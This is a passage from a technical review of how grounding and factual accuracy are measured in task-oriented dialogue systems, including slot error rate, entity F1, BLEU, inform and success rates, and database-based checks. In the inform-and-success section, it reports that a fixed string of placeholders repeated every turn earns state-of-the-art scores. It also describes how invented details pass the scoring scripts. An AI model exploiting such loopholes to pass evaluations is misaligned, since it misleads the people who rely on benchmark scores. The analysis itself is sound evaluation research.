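The gates seem to help, but the ranking step also improved all the neural results. It heavily penalized slot errors, so the researchers selected sentences partly by the same count they then reported. Human judges saw a smaller difference, rating the two-layer SC-LSTM at 2.58 out of 3 for informativeness, against 2.46 for an older language model with a slot error rate of 8.70% on restaurants. On the noisy E2E data, where a script counted errors in the finished text, the SC-LSTM had the 31.51% error rate reported earlier.

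Scripts that check finished text also make mistakes. In their study of noisy data, Dušek and colleagues checked 200 human-written descriptions by hand and found that their script had a slot error rate of 4.2%, with errors in 39 of the descriptions. The script is probably more accurate on generated sentences, because generators vary their wording less than people do, but a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two generators still means little.

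Scripts may be weakest at detecting added content. Dušek and colleagues also asked crowd workers to mark missing and added information in the output of the 21 E2E Challenge systems they examined. Depending on the system, the workers reported additions with nothing missing in 6% to 19% of sentences, while the script reported them in 0% to 6%. The results differed most for TUDA, a system that fills in handwritten templates, where the workers reported such additions in 19% of sentences and the script reported none. Nobody checked the workers' answers, so some of those additions may not be real. But the script could find only the phrases its patterns covered, and no set of patterns can cover every detail a system might invent.

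Slot error rate also doesn't measure whether the list itself is correct. If an earlier step wrongly puts Casa Pilar in the list, a sentence that faithfully recommends it has no slot errors.

### Entity F1

A system that reads database records directly may have no such list. For their in-car dialogues, Eric and colleagues instead compared the database values in each response with those in the human assistant's response at the same point. Write $G_i$ for the set of values in the human response and $S_i$ for the set in the system's. Precision and recall are

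$$P = \frac{\sum_i |G_i \cap S_i|}{\sum_i |S_i|}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i |G_i \cap S_i|}{\sum_i |G_i|}$$

and entity F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The sums run over the whole test set (micro-averaging), so a response with many values has more influence than a response with one.

Raghu, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Constraint based Knowledge Base Distillation in End-to-End Task Oriented Dialogs*, found a flaw in comparing entities as sets. In their example, the human assistant asks which of two appointments the driver means, one on the 8th at 11am and one on Wednesday at 11am. If a system gives only "8th", repeated four times, its answer as a set contains one value, which is correct. Raghu and colleagues proposed multiset entity F1, which counts every mention. Both scores are shown below for this response and for one that mentions only the appointment on the 8th at 11am.

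| Response | Score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8th" four times | Set | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| "8th" four times | Multiset | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| "8th" and "11am" | Set | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| "8th" and "11am" | Multiset | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.67 |

Using multiset F1 instead of entity F1 changes how some published models rank. On the Stanford in-car dialogues, DFNet led GLMP by 62.7 to 59.6 on entity F1 but trailed it by 56.7 to 59.6 on multiset F1. On MultiWOZ, no model for which Raghu and colleagues gave both scores lost more than 0.6 points. Their model, CDNet, came first on both scores in all three corpora they used.

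Counting repetitions still does not show which value belongs to which record. If the human wrote "Taberna is cheap and Espana is moderate", a system could answer "Taberna is moderate and Espana is cheap". Both of the system's statements would be false, but the answer would get a perfect 1.0 on either version because it contains the same four values.

A more basic problem is that entity F1 compares the response with what one human clerk happened to choose, and does not use the database to judge whether the response is right. Suppose a user asks for Spanish food in the centre without mentioning price, and Taberna and Espana both fit. The clerk wrote "How about Taberna?" and the system writes "How about Espana?" The responses share no values, so the system scores zero. It would also score zero for "How about Casa Pilar?", a restaurant that is not in the database.

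In longer responses, an invented value can even score higher than a real but incorrect one. If the reference is "Taberna serves Spanish food in the centre", replacing Taberna with Espana, a real restaurant, leaves two of three values correct, for an F1 of 0.67. Replacing it with Casa Pilar, which does not exist, gives the same result if the scorer recognises Casa Pilar as a restaurant. But a scorer that finds values by looking them up in a list of known ones will miss the name and count only "Spanish" and "centre". Both are correct, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.80.

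Correct alternatives are common in MultiWOZ. *Multi-Grained Knowledge Retrieval for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog* (2023) describes a version of the data in which each dialogue comes with seven entities, all of which meet the user's goal. A system choosing among them at random would pick the same entity as the clerk one time in seven. The equivalent tables for CamRest676 contain 1.93 entities on average. This difference may partly explain why CDNet's entity F1 was 68.6 on CamRest676 but only 38.7 on MultiWOZ, though MultiWOZ is also harder because it has more domains and longer tasks.

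Researchers use the name "entity F1" for several different calculations. *Multi-level Memory for Task Oriented Dialogs* (2018) notes that an earlier paper had reported recall alone as micro F1. Recall does not penalize extra values, so a system could score 100% by listing the whole restaurant table. Eric and colleagues converted values to canonical forms before scoring, giving each value one standard label however the speaker phrases it. *Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever* (2019) used the values as they appear and argued that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

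More recently, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, gave the same name to a score based only on the records that the model creates, updates or deletes. The score compares these changes with those the task required, and drops to zero if the model alters a table it should have left alone. For a booking system, it would show whether the reservation exists, but a false description of the restaurant would not affect it.

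### Inform and success rates

Most MultiWOZ papers report two scores for whole dialogues. The inform rate is the share of dialogues in which the system offers a suitable entity, and the success rate is the share in which it also provides everything the user asked for. The usual script computes both scores from delexicalised responses.

1. At each turn of a test dialogue, the system receives the recorded conversation and writes a belief state and a response with placeholders.
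2. If the response contains a name placeholder, the script queries the database with the belief state and notes the venues that come back.
3. The script compares those venues with the ones that satisfy the user's goal. If they agree in every domain where the user needs a venue, the dialogue counts towards the inform rate.
4. For the success rate, the script also checks that a placeholder for each requested item, such as [phone], appeared somewhere in the system's responses.

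Suppose a user wants to find a cheap Spanish restaurant in the centre and get its phone number. The system records the right belief state and writes, "[name] is a family-run place with a lovely terrace." One turn later it adds, "The number is [phone], and I've reserved your usual table." The query returns Taberna and both placeholders are present, so the dialogue passes both checks. The database supports none of the claims about the family, the terrace or the reservation, but the script misses them because it checks only the placeholders in the text. The system could also recommend Casa Pilar by name in the same message without lowering its score.

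Similarly, the script accepts a [reference] placeholder wherever it appears, even if no booking took place. It therefore cannot detect errors like the invented reference number that AuGPT gave one of its human testers.

The standard scoring script relies on placeholders. *Learning Knowledge Bases with Parameters for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2020) points out that the script therefore cannot score end-to-end models that write real names and produce no belief state. The researchers had to write a scorer for plain text.

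A system can score well on inform and success even if no user could hold a conversation with it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Induced Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems Through Look-Forward Motivated Goals* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier finding about a fixed response made up of six placeholders: name, phone, address, postcode, reference and ID. Repeating this string at every turn, whatever the user says, gives state-of-the-art inform and success rates under the standardised script, because the string always contains whatever the user may have requested and the belief state determines the venue.

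Wu, Alnuhait and colleagues (2023), in *Using Textual Interface to Align External Knowledge*, criticize these evaluations in general for concentrating on the response before the software fills in its values and neglecting the completed response, which is the only one a user sees.

Fixed test dialogues also distort scores, because the recorded user is answering the human clerk. If the clerk recommended Taberna while the system asked about price, the user may still ask for Taberna's phone number next. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) calls this policy mismatch and measures its effect by letting systems talk to a simulated user. One model, MTTOD, had a success rate of 85.4% on the recorded dialogues and 91.0% with the simulated user. After both the system and the simulated user were trained further with reinforcement learning, the inform and success rates reached nearly 98%.

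Hu and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. Their system's best success rate was 85.8% on recorded dialogues but 69.2% when GPT-4 played the user and judged the outcome. The two studies used different systems, simulated users and definitions of success, so they don't settle whether recorded dialogues are too harsh or too lenient, but they do show that a success rate depends heavily on who or what the system is talking to.

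### Comparing published MultiWOZ results

For several years, research groups also computed these scores differently. Nekvinda and Dušek re-evaluated seven end-to-end systems and six policy-optimisation systems, which receive the correct belief state and learn only how to respond. They made the conditions as equal as they could and concluded that the published scores were not directly comparable, because groups had prepared the data and reported BLEU, inform and success inconsistently. They also criticised the definitions of the scores as insufficient or incomplete.

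Two equally good systems can get different BLEU scores because their developers chose different placeholders for delexicalisation. For example, "Taberna is in the centre" could become "[name] is in the [area]" or "[restaurant name] is in the centre". The second version is harder to match because the system has to produce the word "centre" instead of a placeholder and also specify the type of venue.

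Scripts can differ just as much in how they match venues. Suppose the user wants a cheap Spanish restaurant but the system leaves "cheap" out of its belief state, so the query returns Taberna and Espana, only one of which is cheap. One script might pass the dialogue because at least one restaurant fits the goal. Another might fail it because one does not, and a third might pick a restaurant at random and pass the dialogue half the time. A paper using any of these scripts could describe its result as the share of dialogues in which the system offered a suitable venue.

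If published systems were scored by different rules, a lead of a few points in a table copied from their papers is weak evidence that one system is better. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) notes that Nekvinda and Dušek released a standard set of scoring scripts, which the MultiWOZ website adopted. Shared scripts make scores comparable, but the scores still do not measure grounding.

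Many papers also add the scores together:

$$\text{Combined} = \text{BLEU} + 0.5 \times (\text{Inform} + \text{Success})$$

All three range from 0 to 100, so a one-point gain in BLEU cancels out a two-point fall in the success rate. A system could fail two more users in every hundred and keep the same combined score if its wording were slightly closer to the clerks'.

### BLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how many of the word sequences in a response also occur in a human reference:

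$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the response's $n$-word sequences that match the reference, with limited credit for repeats. BP is a brevity penalty that equals 1 unless the response is shorter than the reference. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, but one sentence is enough to show the problem.

Suppose the clerk wrote "Taberna is a cheap Spanish restaurant in the centre" and the system writes "Espana is a cheap Spanish restaurant in the centre". The response is false, since Espana is moderate. It matches 8 of 9 single words, 7 of 8 pairs, 6 of 7 triples and 5 of 6 four-word sequences, so

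$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\tfrac{5}{9}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.86$$

A second system writes, "You could try Taberna, which does inexpensive Spanish food." The response is correct, but it shares only "Taberna" and "Spanish" with the reference and no two-word sequence, so its BLEU score is zero. BLEU gives the one word that makes the first response false no more weight than "restaurant" or "the".

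Delexicalisation removes even that small penalty. Both the clerk's sentence and the false one become "[name] is a [price range] [food] restaurant in the [area]", so the false one scores a perfect 1.0.

Eric and colleagues reported BLEU mainly to see how well their model reproduced the language of the data, which is a reasonable use. They also cited research in which BLEU agreed with human judgements better for task-oriented dialogue than for open-ended chat. But in the E2E Challenge, BLEU and four similar scores all had correlations below 0.2 with human ratings of quality and naturalness. The workers who judged quality could see the list of facts, so correctness should have influenced their ratings, though the ratings were not about grounding alone.

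Raghu and colleagues found the same disagreement when CDNet scored lower than two competing models on BLEU for MultiWOZ. Two judges rated responses from 75 dialogues for usefulness, given the conversation and the database, and for how human they sounded.

| Model | BLEU | Appropriateness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EER | 13.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| FG2Seq | 14.6 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| CDNet | 11.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

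The model with the lowest BLEU score had the highest ratings, but the margins were small and only two people gave ratings. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) similarly found that, in chat that draws on retrieved material, scores based on word overlap followed a different pattern from the judgements of both people and language models.

Large language models make the mismatch more visible because they do not naturally write like the clerks in a corpus. *Synergizing In-context Learning with Hints for End-to-end Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (2024) describes a GPT-4-based system that beat every supervised model in the comparison on entity F1 but did poorly on BLEU. *Benchmarks Underestimate the Readiness of Multi-lingual Dialogue Agents* (2024) identifies length as one reason. In six languages, prompted language models had BLEU scores between 22.6 and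 34.5, against 26.8 to 46.4 for the best fine-tuned models, and the prompted models' responses were 24% to 73% more verbose. Words absent from the reference lower BLEU by the same amount whether the model invented them or copied them from the right record.

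## Checking what the system said against the database itself

A more direct test is to check the facts in a system's answers against the database. The organisers of the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge added such a test to their human evaluation. *Multi-Domain Task Completion Dialog Challenge II at DSTC9* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Ten teams entered systems for the MultiWOZ tourist tasks, and one of the entries was AuGPT.

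### Success with and without a database check

Paid online workers, who could not see the database, received a goal, chatted with a system and said whether it had succeeded. Workers who said yes then entered the values the goal asked for, such as a phone number, and the organisers checked whether these matched a database record. The organisers ran 500 conversations for each of the top seven teams.

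| System | Success according to users | Success with the database check | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint winner based on PLATO-2 | 79.4% | 70.2% | 9.2 points |
| Joint winner based on GPT-2 | 80.8% | 68.8% | 12.0 points |
| AuGPT | 82.6% | 62.0% | 20.6 points |
| Organisers' baseline | 82.4% | 56.8% | 25.6 points |

AuGPT would have ranked first among the ten teams, and the PLATO-2 system fourth, if only users' judgments of success had counted. The database check showed that about a quarter of the conversations AuGPT's users considered successful had failed, compared with roughly one in nine for the PLATO-2 system.

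A user who asks for a restaurant's phone number and gets a plausible one has no reason to object, even if it is wrong. The workers also rated how appropriate the responses were, giving AuGPT 4.41 out of 5 and the PLATO-2 system 4.47. These ratings are almost equal, although the PLATO-2 system's success rate with the database check was 8.2 percentage points higher.

Some of the drop may come from workers copying values wrongly rather than from systems inventing them. The drop also misses some invented content, because the organisers looked up only the values a worker had been told to obtain. A system could falsely add that the restaurant had a terrace without affecting its score.

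Li and colleagues did not test why some systems dropped less than others, but differences in design may explain some of it. PLATO-2 generated a belief state, an action and a response together, then queried the database and revised the action to fit the result. If the action changed, the model generated a new response. Kulhánek and colleagues concluded that grounding was AuGPT's main weakness and suspected that their new method of delexicalisation was the cause. The baseline used 76 small recurrent networks to select dialogue acts, not a pre-trained language model, yet it had the largest drop of the four, so fluent text generation can't be the only cause.

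Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) describe the other joint winner's partial check in *A Hybrid Task-Oriented Dialog System with Domain and Task Adaptive Pretraining*. In one conversation, the model wrote that it had made a reservation for [day] at 13:00, although the user had not given a day. The software could not fill the placeholder, so it rejected the response and used the model's second choice, a question about food. Zhang and colleagues also rewrote booking confirmations to list the departure station, destination, time and price. Users can compare most of these with what they asked for, but they still can't tell whether the train exists.

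The organisers also applied a database check to 1,000 simulated conversations per system. AuGPT came seventh in these, with a success rate of 57.8%, but third with human users. Li and colleagues suggest that poor grounding partly explains the discrepancy. However, AuGPT still ranked third with human users when the database check was applied, at 62.0%, so the simulated and real users must have differed in some other way.

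### Labelling the source of a conflict

Asking people to look up facts is slow, and it shows only that a conversation failed, without identifying the response at fault. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD*, built a dataset for training models to find contradictions in individual responses. It has three yes-or-no labels:

- **User query inconsistency:** the response conflicts with the user's latest message.
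- **Dialogue history inconsistency:** it conflicts with something earlier in the conversation.
- **Knowledge base inconsistency:** it conflicts with the database.

In one example, a driver has been told about a petrol station called Valero and asks for directions there that avoid heavy traffic. The system replies that it has found a route to Willows Market, despite heavy traffic. All three labels apply because the driver asked for Valero, the earlier conversation was about Valero, and the database lists no traffic near Willows Market.

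Qin, Xie and colleagues started from the Stanford in-car dialogues. To create database conflicts, a program replaced values in the responses with different ones from the table. The other two kinds require an understanding of the conversation, so annotators rewrote those responses by hand, and three more people checked that the results were fluent. Three people then labelled each finished example. On a sample of 1,000, two new annotators agreed closely with the existing labels, with a kappa of 0.81. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.)

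The best model, a fine-tuned version of BART, got all three labels right for 51.3% of responses, compared with 93.2% for people. Even 51.3% overstates the model's skill, because about 35% of the dataset has no conflict of any kind. A program that always answered "no" three times would score around 35% if the test set has the same mix.

| | Query conflict, F1 | History conflict, F1 | Database conflict, F1 | All three labels right |
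|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.744 | 0.510 | 0.761 | 51.3% |
| People | 0.962 | 0.805 | 0.920 | 93.2% |

BART did worst at detecting conflicts with the dialogue history, which often requires working out what a phrase like "the address" refers to. It also made mistakes with large tables, and in one case with 49 rows it reported a database conflict that did not exist. Cutting off the input was probably not the main problem, because Longformer could process 3,000 tokens, compared with 512 for most of the models, and still got just 49.7% of responses completely right.

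These are small models from 2020 or earlier, so the results show little about what a current language model could do with the same examples. The errors were also planted. Qin, Xie and colleagues did test BART on real output from four dialogue systems, and its scores correlated at 0.9 with the rates at which people found contradictions. But with only four systems, this is weak evidence that BART can rank systems, and no evidence that it can be trusted on a single response.

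### Consistency as a constraint problem

Labruna and colleagues replace the trained classifier with explicit rules. They treat a conversation as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a program looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* had proposed the same idea in 2024, using the same example of three restaurants.

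The variables are the parts of the conversation that mention a slot value or a number of records. There are six kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Each value is of the right type for its slot | "A restaurant in the expensive" |
| C2 | Linked mentions of a slot have the same value | The user wants Spanish food and the system offers Lebanese |
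| C3 | Values listed for one slot in the same utterance differ | "Would you like cheap or cheap?" |
| C4 | If the system says nothing matches, no record does | "There are no Lebanese restaurants", when Beirut is in the table |
| C5 | If the system says there are matches, at least one record fits | "We have many Lebanese restaurants in the north" |
| C6 | A stated number equals the number of matching records | "There are three Spanish restaurants", when there are two |

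Take the wrong count from the table of Taberna, Espana and Beirut. The user asks for Spanish food, and the system says that three restaurants serve Spanish food. Let $x_1$ be the food the user asks for, $x_2$ the number the system gives and $x_3$ the food the system mentions. The constraints are

$$x_1, x_3 \in \{\text{Spanish}, \text{Lebanese}\}$$

$$x_1 = x_3$$

$$|\{i \in \text{KB} : \text{food}_i = x_3\}| = x_2$$

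where KB is the database and $i$ is a record in it. The solver finds every combination that satisfies all of them, and here there are only two: (Spanish, two, Spanish) and (Lebanese, one, Lebanese). The actual conversation is (Spanish, three, Spanish), so it is inconsistent. The nearest solution differs in one place, which gives the correction: change "three" to "two".

The nearest solution can be the wrong correction. Suppose the system had instead said that one restaurant serves Lebanese food. The conversation would then be (Spanish, one, Lebanese), and the smallest change would be to change the user's request from Spanish to Lebanese food. A practical version would have to hold the user's words fixed.

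C2 is also harder to apply when users change their minds. If someone asks for Spanish food and later decides on Lebanese, both values are legitimate, but a rule requiring them to match would report an error. Labruna and colleagues define C2 for mentions that share a slot and a value, yet they count offering Lebanese food to a user who wants Spanish as a violation. Detecting violations therefore requires determining which mentions should agree, which may not be possible from the words alone.

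### How well the solver detects errors

For the test, Labruna and colleagues used 108 MultiWOZ dialogues, each with a small matching database. They left half unchanged and randomly altered slot values in the rest to create errors. They then compared several ways of finding the variables:

| Source of the variables | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole dialogue | 75.9% |
| MultiWOZ annotations, one turn at a time | 79.0% |
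| MultiWOZ annotations, whole dialogue | 91.6% |

The fully automatic version, with GPT-4o, misclassified 26 of the 108 dialogues. Labruna and colleagues attribute most of these errors to GPT-4o's extraction of the variables, which fits the much better result with human annotations. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so a newer one might come closer to that result. Labruna and colleagues report only accuracy, which does not show how many errors the detector missed or how many correct dialogues it rejected.

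The test also favours the method in two ways. First, the planted errors were altered slot values, which the constraints are designed to catch. Second, the researchers discarded about 10% of the MultiWOZ dialogues they inspected, partly based on the solver's output, to make sure that the unaltered dialogues were consistent. The test may therefore have excluded some correct dialogues that the solver would have rejected.

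The detector would miss other errors because it never extracts the details involved. GPT-4o's final instructions are to keep only area, food and price. "Casa Pilar serves cheap Spanish food in the centre" then becomes cheap, Spanish and centre, and the solver accepts it because Taberna fits all three. It would accept "Espana serves cheap Spanish food in the centre" for the same reason, even though Espana is moderately priced. The detector would also miss errors about phone numbers, addresses and terraces. The published prompts contain no instruction to extract counts either, so it is unclear how the automatic version would obtain the "three" in the worked example.

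Labruna and colleagues also used the solver to grade language models. They removed the slot values from 950 MultiWOZ dialogues and asked each model to fill the gaps from a database. GPT-4o and o1 satisfied every constraint in 14% of dialogues, and Llama-3.1 8B in 3%. Always choosing the most common value for the slot would have achieved 6%. Dropping C6, the constraint on exact counts, raised the share of fully consistent dialogues to 21%, while dropping any other single constraint gave 15%, so the models seem particularly weak at counting records. These figures don't show how often a booking system would mislead someone, because the models also had to fill in the user's side of the conversation, and one bad value out of roughly ten made the whole dialogue fail.

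### What the 59% figure counts

In their introduction, Labruna and colleagues cite a finding that open-source language models produce up to 59% misalignments "per dialogue". The figure comes from *Are you a Good Assistant?*, a 2024 study by Labruna, Brenna and colleagues, where it has a different meaning.

In the study, one copy of Llama-3 8B played a tourist and another played the booking assistant, with 70 restaurants from the MultiWOZ database in its prompt. From 262 of the resulting dialogues, GPT-4o picked out the 656 assistant turns that needed checking against the database. It then judged each turn on alignment, which means that the turn does not contradict the database, and grounding, which means that it adds nothing from outside the database.

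| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Aligned turns | 41.46% |
| Grounded turns | 38.26% |
| Turns that are both | 26.35% |
| Dialogues in which every turn is both | 8.78% |

The 59% (58.54% before rounding) is 100% minus the figure in the first row. It is the share of turns referring to the database that GPT-4o judged to contradict it. About 91% of whole dialogues had at least one error of either kind.

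The reliability of these figures depends on the judge. When GPT-4o received a whole dialogue at once, its agreement with human annotators on 30 dialogues was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.15 for alignment and 0.06 for grounding. Judging one turn at a time raised these to 0.68 and 0.49. The whole-dialogue method had put alignment at 49.73% across all 1,311 dialogues, so the method of judging may have changed the main figure by several points.

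Another problem with the grounding score is that the assistant had instructions to give the user a *random* reservation number once it had found a restaurant. These numbers are not in the database, so GPT-4o may have marked some turns as ungrounded when the assistant was only following its prompt. The 59% figure should be less affected, since an invented reservation number doesn't contradict anything in a table of restaurants.

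### Building a database from the conversation

The remaining approach does not need an existing database. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, ask a language model to build one in SQL, a standard language for storing and querying tables. Their detector, TeQHallu, makes five calls to the model:

1. Inspect the tables that exist so far.
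2. Check which facts from the source text are missing.
3. Add those facts, creating new columns if necessary.
4. Write queries to look up the claims in the response.
5. Compare the results with the model's own first judgement and decide.

Vukovic and colleagues tested it on the task-oriented dialogues in *DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Chen and colleagues generated these by having two copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 talk to each other about scenarios such as MultiWOZ bookings and bus routes. They edited the user's side where it sounded unnatural, and annotators labelled the assistant's side for hallucinations. Of the 210 task-oriented dialogues, 75 (35.7%) contained a hallucination. Chen and colleagues had filtered about 4,000 dialogues down to 1,103 across all types of conversation, partly to balance the good and bad examples, so the 35.7% isn't an estimate of how often the models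 hallucinate.

Their categories also cover more than conflict with a database. A response can be non-factual, incoherent, irrelevant or overreliant, where "overreliant" means that the model accepted a false or unanswerable premise. The non-factual label depends on what is true in the real world, so an annotator might accept a restaurant that exists in Cambridge even if the booking system doesn't list it.

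The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Dialogues flagged | Correctly flagged, out of 75 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 210 | 75 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4 alone | 31 | 23 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4 with TeQHallu | 90 | 48 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 198 | 73 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with TeQHallu | 73 | 43 | 58.1 |

Without TeQHallu, GPT-4 missed most hallucinations and Gemini flagged almost every dialogue. TeQHallu corrected both faults, but the final scores are only about 5.5 points higher than flagging every dialogue would score. With Gemini, the detector missed 32 of the 75 bad dialogues and wrongly flagged 30 good ones.

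On DiaHalu, TeQHallu builds its database from the dialogue it is checking, so the experiment mainly tests whether the dialogue is consistent. If the assistant says that Taberna is cheap and later that it is expensive, the stored record can expose the conflict. But if the assistant invents Casa Pilar and describes it the same way throughout, Casa Pilar becomes a record, and every query about it confirms what the assistant said. The model might still catch the invention when it makes its judgement in the last step, but the database would not help it do so.

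Vukovic and colleagues also tried a database built from all of MultiWOZ, and F1 fell from 58.1 to 56.8. They say the extra information made the check too strict. But the difference is a single dialogue, since the detector flagged 73 dialogues in both cases and was right about 42 instead of 43. Also, only 87 of the 210 dialogues were based on MultiWOZ.

RAGTruth, a dataset that pairs each response with the material it was meant to use, provides better evidence about outside records. On its descriptions written from Yelp business data, TeQHallu raised Gemini's F1 from 85.0 to 88.4, with precision rising by about 10 points and recall falling by 5.5. Translating text into tables can lose information, and a manual check of 150 documents from across RAGTruth found that 14.7% of the resulting databases were incomplete. A booking system already has its table, so it could skip the translation and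 query the real records, but Vukovic and colleagues did not test this.

### What each check requires and misses

| Check | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human users plus a lookup (the 2021 challenge) | People to hold the conversations, a goal and the database | Invented details that the user was not told to ask for |
| Trained classifier (CI-ToD) | Thousands of labelled responses and the database | Many conflicts with earlier turns |
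| Constraint solver | The database and correctly extracted variables | False names and phone numbers, if it extracts only area, food and price |
| GPT-4o judging each turn | The database in the prompt and several model calls per turn | Conflicts with anything before the user's latest message |
| TeQHallu on DiaHalu | Five model calls and the dialogue itself | Inventions that the system repeats consistently |

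The constraint solver and the turn-by-turn judge have complementary strengths for developers who already have a database. The solver counts records exactly and can compare distant parts of a conversation, but it depends on a list of slots chosen in advance. GPT-4o, the judge, can assess any claim, including one about a terrace, but it agreed with people less when the table grew from 10 restaurants to 70. Giving the judge only the record for the restaurant under discussion could reduce that problem, provided the system named a restaurant that exists.

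Checking a booking also requires a log of completed reservations. If a system says it has reserved a table at Taberna for 7pm, the restaurant's database record can confirm the name and address, but not whether the reservation was made.

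## Learning to predict what the user wants and to read the query result

Checking a response can catch an invented fact only after the model has written it. The basic way to prevent this is to train one model both to write the belief state, which a program uses to query the database, and to write the response with the query result in its input. This is a simple case of multi-task training, since the model learns from a separate loss for each task.

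### Deriving the two losses

Kulhánek and colleagues derive their formula for AuGPT from ordinary rules of probability. Write $c$ for the conversation, $b$ for a belief state, $d$ for a database result and $r$ for the response. The probability of a response is a sum over every belief state and every result that could have led to it:

$$p(r \mid c) = \sum_b \sum_d p(r \mid d, b, c)\; p(d \mid b, c)\; p(b \mid c)$$

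Because the query is deterministic, $p(d \mid b, c)$ is 1 when $d = \mathrm{Query}(b)$ and 0 for every other result. Only one term of the inner sum survives, which leaves the formula from the start of the report:

$$p(r \mid c) = \sum_b p(r \mid \mathrm{Query}(b), b, c)\; p(b \mid c)$$

Suppose a user asks for cheap Spanish food, and the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to the correct belief state, 0.15 to one that says only "Spanish", and 0.05 to "Lebanese, cheap". Suppose the model always offers a restaurant, and the software chooses at random when several match. The correct belief state leads to Taberna, the second leads to Taberna or Espana with equal chances, and the third leads to Beirut. The model therefore offers Taberna with probability 0.80 + 0.075 = 0.875. It offers an unsuitable restaurant with probability 0.125, always because the belief state is wrong.

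Training doesn't need the sum, because annotators have labelled the correct belief state $b^*$ for each turn. The model only has to make the label and the clerk's response probable together:

$$\log p(b^*, r \mid c) = \log p(b^* \mid c) + \log p(r \mid \mathrm{Query}(b^*), b^*, c)$$

The labelled belief state is one term of the full sum, so this quantity can never exceed $\log p(r \mid c)$. Reversing the signs and splitting each part into tokens gives the two losses:

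$$\mathcal{L}_B = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(b_t \mid b_{<t}, c)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid r_{<t}, d, b, c)$$

Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) use both objectives in *SOLOIST* and call the second one grounded response generation. That name overstates what the objective does, because it still trains the model to reproduce the clerk's wording. The substantive addition is $\mathcal{L}_B$, which directly trains the model to search for what the user wants.

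### Sequicity and SimpleTOD

Earlier trackers usually had a separate classifier for each slot, which chose from a fixed list of values. *Sequicity* (Lei, Jin and colleagues, 2018) used a single network that wrote the belief state as a short piece of text. For the user who wants cheap Spanish food and an address, the text would be roughly "Spanish; cheap" followed by "address". At each turn the network receives only its previous belief text, its previous response and the user's new message, so the belief text has to include anything it needs from earlier turns. A program then searches the database and reports only whether it found no match, one match or several. A second decoder takes this result as an extra input and writes the response, copying words from the belief text where needed.

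A network that copies values can handle values that were not in its training data. Lei and colleagues tested this by attaching a meaningless suffix to values in the test dialogues, and Sequicity still performed well even when they altered every value. They think it had learned sentence patterns such as "I would like … food" and copied whatever filled the gap. But Sequicity stores values without slot names, so when a user switches from Spanish to Lebanese food, it may keep both. A script then looks up which slot each value belongs to and deletes the older value when two share a slot, which works only for values on its list.

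Lei and colleagues also removed parts of the system, with these results on CamRest676 and the Stanford in-car dialogues:

| Version | Match rate, CamRest676 | Success F1, CamRest676 | Match rate, in-car | Success F1, in-car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.927 | 0.854 | 0.845 | 0.811 |
| Without the database result | 0.927 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.759 |
| Without the belief text | 0.888 | 0.809 | 0.628 | 0.755 |

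The match rate is the share of dialogues in which the system produced the right search terms, and success F1 compares the items the user requested with those the system provided. Without belief text, the network had to find the search terms in the whole conversation at every turn, and it did much worse on the in-car dialogues. Removing the database result lowered success F1, and the system tended to reply with stock sentences such as "you are welcome". It could not affect the match rate, because the system produces the search terms before it receives the result.

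SimpleTOD, which puts everything into one sequence for a single language model, gave the opposite result. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained versions with different database information and tested them on MultiWOZ 2.0:

| Database information in the input | Inform | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Result taken from the dataset's labels | 78.1 | 63.4 |
| Number of matches for the model's own query | 81.4 | 69.7 |
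| None | 84.4 | 70.1 |

The best version received no information from the database. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues point to conflicts between belief states and the database, including restaurant names spelled differently in the two. A misspelled name could make a query return nothing even though the clerk went on to recommend the restaurant. A model trained on such cases would learn not to rely on the number of results.

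The scoring script may also explain part of the result. It runs its own query whenever a response contains a name placeholder, so a model that offers a venue without access to the count can still get credit if the query finds a suitable one. A real user would notice the difference sooner, because without the count the model has no basis for deciding when to say that nothing matches.

### SOLOIST and task-grounded pre-training

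SimpleTOD depended heavily on starting from a pre-trained language model. Its six-layer version got the whole belief state right in 16.5% of turns when it started from random weights, and in 54.5% when it started from DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2. But the web text used to train GPT-2 contains few examples of someone querying a database and reporting the result.

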